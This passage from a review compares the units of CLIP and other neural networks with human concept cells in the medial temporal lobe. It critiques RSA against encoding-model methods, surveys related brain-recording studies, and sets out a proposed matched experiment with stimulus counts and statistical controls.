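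The features came from models other than CLIP. Two image classifiers, ResNet-101 and AlexNet, supplied the features for appearance. For meaning, the model ALBEF wrote a caption for each picture, and the language model SGPT turned the caption into a list of numbers. ResMem, a network trained on people's memory for pictures, supplied features for memorability, which is how likely people are to remember a picture.

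By RSA, 12 neurons in the ImageNet task and five in the COCO task matched the features for meaning. The paper reports these as 10.17% and 9.43%, which implies totals of about 118 and 53 neurons rather than 1,237 and 533. At the 5% false alarm rate, about six and three neurons would have matched by chance, so perhaps half of the matches are false positives, though the excess is significant in both tasks. Seven neurons matched memorability in the COCO task. The number that matched appearance was not significant in either task.

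RSA is also a poor way to find individual concept cells. For a single neuron, the distance between two pictures is the difference in its firing rate. If a neuron fires for only one picture out of 500, the distance is near zero for all but 499 of the 124,750 pairs, even for pictures as different as a cat and a car. These distances can't closely match those in a detailed map of meaning, however reliably the neuron responds to its concept, so RSA favours neurons with broad, graded responses.

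The choice of method also affected the larger recordings. Wang and colleagues measured fast electrical activity at 285 MTL electrode contacts that responded to pictures. RSA found a significant number that followed meaning (31) but not appearance. With encoding models, 38 followed meaning and 51 followed appearance. The conclusion that the MTL follows meaning more than appearance therefore depends partly on how one compares the model with the brain.

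### Language models and the temporal pole

The temporal pole, at the front end of the temporal lobe, is important for general knowledge about the world but lies outside the MTL as this comparison defines it. *Concept cells in the temporal pole and the posterior cingulate cortex* (Dornier, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) reports neurons there with the properties of concept cells. A conference abstract from March describes 177 temporal-pole neurons, and a later poster by Dornier and colleagues raises the count to 239, out of 1,146 neurons from 27 patients. The patients saw written names and pictures of famous people, buildings and objects.

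To test whether the neurons responded to meaning, the researchers labeled each stimulus and embedded the label with a language model. They then used regression to check whether stimuli with similar embeddings produced similar firing. The poster gives the example of a neuron that responded to the car maker BMW and to a picture of its headquarters.

The responses in the temporal pole came earlier than those in the hippocampus, which would fit a route from general knowledge into memory. Recordings of firing can't establish the researchers' further claim that these neurons are the basis of semantic knowledge. This also isn't a comparison with CLIP's multimodal units, because the language model received labels in place of the pictures the patient saw. It necessarily treats a photograph and a drawing alike if they have the same label.

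### How close anyone has come with CLIP

No published study appears to have predicted the firing of individual concept cells from CLIP. Several have used CLIP or a close relative with coarser recordings:

| Study | Model | Brain recording |
|---|---|---|
| *Revealing Vision-Language Integration in the Brain with Multimodal Networks* (2024) | SLIP and other multimodal models | 1,090 electrodes inside the brain, during films |
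| *Uncovering Brain-Like Hierarchical Patterns in Vision-Language Models through fMRI-Based Neural Encoding* (2025) | Individual units of CLIP and of another model, METER | fMRI |
| *Concept2Brain* | CLIP's final encodings of pictures and text | Electrodes on the scalp |

The film study's brain recordings came closest to the level of single neurons, but each electrode picked up the combined activity of many cells. SLIP models were among the best predictors of that activity. On the model side, the 2025 fMRI study came closest to a unit-to-neuron comparison because it examined single units, though it compared them with voxels.

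Researchers could now make a first attempt without recruiting any patients. In *Human neuron activity during an 83-minute movie*, Darcher, Gerken and colleagues (2026) released the recordings from the patients who watched *500 Days of Summer*. Anyone with the film could run its frames through CLIP and fit an encoding model to each recorded unit. This would test how well CLIP predicts MTL activity in general, but not whether it predicts the activity of concept cells, because most of the patients didn't know the actors and the film doesn't present each character as a photograph, a drawing and a name.

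### The missing experiment

A matched experiment could follow the two-stage design from 2005. After a morning screening session, the researchers would choose four people who had each activated a neuron. In the afternoon, the patient and CLIP would both get the following images for each person:

| Stimulus | Number |
|---|---|
| Photographs of the person | 6 |
| Drawings of the person | 3 |
| Images of the person's written name | 2 |
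| Photographs of strangers who look similar | 3 |
| Drawings of those strangers | 2 |
| Photographs of associates who look different | 3 |
| Images of an associate's written name | 1 |
| Images of unrelated names with similar spelling | 2 |

That makes 88 images for the four people, about as many as in an average 2005 session. The look-alikes would reveal any feature neurons of the kind that Cao and colleagues found. Both the patient and CLIP would have to recognise each of the four people, which rules out most relatives. The researchers could check whether CLIP recognises them by having it choose between captions.

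Spike counts and activations are on different scales, so a common criterion for a response could be based on ranks. An image could count as producing a response if its spike count or activation is higher than those for at least 95% of the images of the same kind (photograph, drawing or written name) that represent other people. A written name would therefore have to rank above all 18 other names. A neuron's response to the same image varies from one presentation to the next, unlike CLIP's, so the researchers would also need to repeat the images and measure how consistent each neuron's rankings are.

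A CLIP layer has so many units that some may match a neuron's responses by chance. If each unrelated unit had a 1% chance of matching a neuron's responses to photographs, a layer of 2,560 units would produce about 26 false matches. The researchers should therefore choose a unit for each neuron using half of the photographs, then test it on the remaining photographs, the drawings and the names.

An encoding model should be tested the same way, with its weights fitted only to photographs. Excluding all of one person's stimuli from the fitting would not work for a very selective neuron. If the neuron responds only to Berry, its responses to everyone else can't be used to predict that it will respond to her. But a model fitted to her photographs should predict the response to her drawing and name, if CLIP and the neuron relate the photographs, drawing and name in the same way.

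The photographs can also be used for a second test. Rey, Gori and colleagues found that you usually can't tell from a neuron's firing which picture of a person the patient is seeing. A CLIP unit that responds much more strongly to some photographs of a person than to others differs from these neurons, even if it passes the rank test on every photograph.

Other models should receive the same images. A face network would show how much of the match for photographs vision alone can explain, and a SLIP model trained without captions would show what captions add. A language model given only the labels would show how much of the match can be explained by knowing who or what each image shows.

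The experiment could realistically find enough neurons. Niediek and colleagues found 86 neurons in 17 patients that responded to both a picture and the matching written name, although the new experiment would have to exclude neurons whose subjects CLIP doesn't recognise. Drawings would take more preparation than photographs or names, because the team would have to make or find them between the morning and afternoon sessions. Alternatively, it could prepare drawings of everyone in the screening set beforehand, including the look-alikes, and show only those it needs.
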